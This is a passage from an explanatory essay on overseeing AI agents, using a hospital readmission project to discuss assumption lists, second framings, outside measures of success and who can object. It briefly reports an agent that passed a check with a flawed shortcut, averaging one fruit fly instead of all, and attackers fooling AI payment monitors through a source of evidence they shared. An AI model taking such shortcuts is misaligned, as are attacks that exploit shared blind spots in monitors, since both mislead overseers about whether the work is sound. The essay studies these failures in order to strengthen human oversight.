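In the hospital example, the manager may read a sensible description of the data, the model and the calls, and approve the plan. The plan depends on phone calls helping the patients most likely to return, but this assumption may not appear in the description. A doctor might question it, because some of those patients may be so ill that they will need to return even if they get a call.

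### Listing assumptions and what would reopen them

The hospital could ask the agent to list its assumptions, along with a sign that would make people reconsider each one. The thresholds below are invented, but someone should choose real ones before seeing the results.

| Assumption | Sign that would reopen it |
|---|---|
| Fewer readmissions mean that patients are doing better | Deaths or observation stays rise |
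| Patients return to this hospital if they become ill | Insurance records show that more than 5% go elsewhere |
| Those most likely to return gain most from a call | Nurses report that most calls lead to no useful action |
| The hospital can reach patients by phone | More than one call in ten fails |

A table like this turns a vague instruction to keep an open mind into something that staff can monitor. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) proposes attaching each assumption to the claims that depend on it, then changing something, such as a software setting, to see whether the system flags the affected claims. The hospital could run a similar test by giving the agent a batch of wrong phone numbers. The paper's proposal is conceptual, with no measurements of how well it works.

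AI models can help write such lists, but they leave things out. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) collected 180 deliberately vague programming requests and AI-written code for each. The code for each request contained an average of 3.8 choices that the request had not settled. For example, a login program might store passwords using an outdated method and still pass any test of logging in. The best open-source setup scored 0.66 out of 1 at identifying these choices, on a measure that penalises both missed and false assumptions. Assumptions in hospital work are probably harder to find, because many don't appear in any code.

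Other researchers have built the list into the agent's routine. *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for theoretical physics, must record how it interprets a problem before it derives anything, and later steps refer back to the interpretations they rely on. Its developers acknowledge that an agent may not realise it has made a choice. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), an agent that is about to carry out a plan must first read it, look for ambiguities, and ask about any unresolved choice that matters. Before reporting, it must also review its results if it has carried out a plan or if the work has passed a set length, by default ten tool calls or five minutes.

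Readers can miss important items in a long list. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project in which agents verified a small operating system. The agents had recorded a serious problem in the design document, but the researchers hadn't read the whole document because it was full of irrelevant detail. They learned of the problem only when they made an agent decide whether the project was finished. A hospital manager who receives 80 assumptions may miss the one about deaths, so the agent or a reviewer should put the assumptions with the worst consequences first.

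### A second framing

A list includes only the assumptions that its writer recognised. To find others, the hospital could give a second person or agent the same aim and background, but not the first agent's plan. The second framer might decide that patients return because they leave without the right medicines, or can't get an appointment with a doctor in the first week. The manager could then compare the two explanations and look at recent cases to see which fits better.

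Nobody seems to have tested whether a second framing finds more errors than an ordinary review of the same length. The operating-system project offers some informal support for a second framing. Its researchers found that agents made implicit assumptions about the goal and got stuck, and that starting new agents from scratch often revealed those assumptions. They did not compare starting over with other methods.

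In a more controlled setting, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests from the histories of real software projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains, because they built on mistakes they hadn't noticed. Telling an agent once, from outside, that its work was wrong recovered part of the loss, but starting afresh without that information did not. When asked to review work, the agents could barely distinguish correct work from incorrect work.

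These findings are compatible because a new agent may avoid an assumption that the first one picked up during its work, but will probably repeat a mistake that comes from shared training or shared records. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which attackers could reliably fool the monitors only through a source of evidence that the monitors shared. A rule that counted independent sources was as safe as the best rule that counted the monitors' votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the voting rule.

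For the same reason, a second agent that reads the same hospital records may add little to the first. The hospital would probably learn more from a ward nurse or from patients who had recently come back. They know things the records leave out, such as whether patients understood their instructions or could afford their medicines.

### A measure outside the agent's framing

The hospital also needs a measure of success that the agent neither chose nor controls. The analyst named in the contract could use the death register and insurance records to count the patients who were alive and out of hospital after 30 days. In the invented results above, this number stays at 750 while the readmission rate falls. The analyst would see that the project had not improved its main outcome, even though every forecast and phone call had gone according to plan.

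The measure can still be wrong. It counts a planned return for surgery as a failure and leaves out patients who are at home but miserable. The hospital could add other measures, but each takes time to collect and gives people another chance to pick whichever looks best. The people running the project should say in advance which measure they will use to decide whether to continue it.

A correct result can also hide a bad method. In the biology lab that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to average the speed of each fruit fly in a video, then average across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the agent passed, and the scientists found the mistake only when they examined its method. A score is most useful when someone also occasionally examines individual cases closely. For example, the analyst might read the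 records of 20 patients who came back and 20 who didn't.

### Who is able to object

Suppose a nurse notices that patients say during the calls that they feel worse but can't get a doctor's appointment for three weeks. The agent's plan assumes that a call will lead to care, and the nurse has evidence that it doesn't. Her evidence helps only if she knows what the plan assumes and can tell someone with the power to change it.

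Passi and Singh argue that users often lack this power. They say people can oversee a system effectively only if they understand what it can do, see what it is doing, control it and step in before the harm is done. Companies tend to provide a pause button or a request for approval, which is easier than explaining the agent's work clearly to users. Users may then take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide who can stop an agent, demand a rerun or contest a result, and give those people time and training to do so.

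This is a reasonable diagnosis, but it comes from fieldwork and interviews, and Passi also worked on the study of 17 developers. Nobody seems to have compared organisations that gave users such powers with similar ones that didn't. Authority alone may also not be enough. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects, because their general checks could not have revealed them.

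### Heavy review or cheap trials

All of these procedures take time. Review with Waypoint took 9.8 minutes longer on average than ordinary review, including the time the agents spent revising. Nobody has measured how often plans are misframed or how many more of them the longer review catches, but suppose that one plan in ten is misframed and that the longer review catches an additional third of these. Developers would then spend almost five extra hours reviewing 30 plans to catch one more misframed plan, which is worthwhile only if fixing that plan later would take longer.

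For a small change to a program, that cost may be low. After ordinary plan review, the agents in the same study took an average of 15 minutes and $3.29 to build a feature. A developer who would recognise the wrong feature on sight can often let the agent build first and throw the result away if necessary. Trying the feature may also teach her what she wants, which a longer discussion of the plan might not.

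The hospital can test some of its assumptions with short trials. About 77 heart failure patients go home every four weeks. If nurses phoned them all for one month, they would learn whether the phone numbers work and whether patients can get appointments. A month is far too short to show whether the calls keep people out of hospital. A randomised trial would need about 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in readmissions from 20% to 15%. Together, the two groups would take nearly two years of the hospital's patients. An increase in deaths from 3% to 4% would take even longer to detect.

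The hospital should therefore spend most of its early effort on the choice of outcome and on changes that could harm patients, because a short trial won't expose mistakes in either. It can leave the timing of the calls and the wording of the letters to trial and error, and go back to the list of assumptions after the first month.

Heavy review at the start makes sense when a mistake is hard to reverse, takes a long time to show or will shape a lot of later work. It also requires reviewers who know enough to recognise a bad framing before seeing results. Small trials are better when failures are quick, visible and harmless, especially if nobody understands the problem well yet. The hardest cases are when a mistake would be irreversible and nobody knows enough to review the plan well. A hospital in that position can start with fewer patients and let an AI agent do less, which gives people time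 to learn before a mistake becomes serious.
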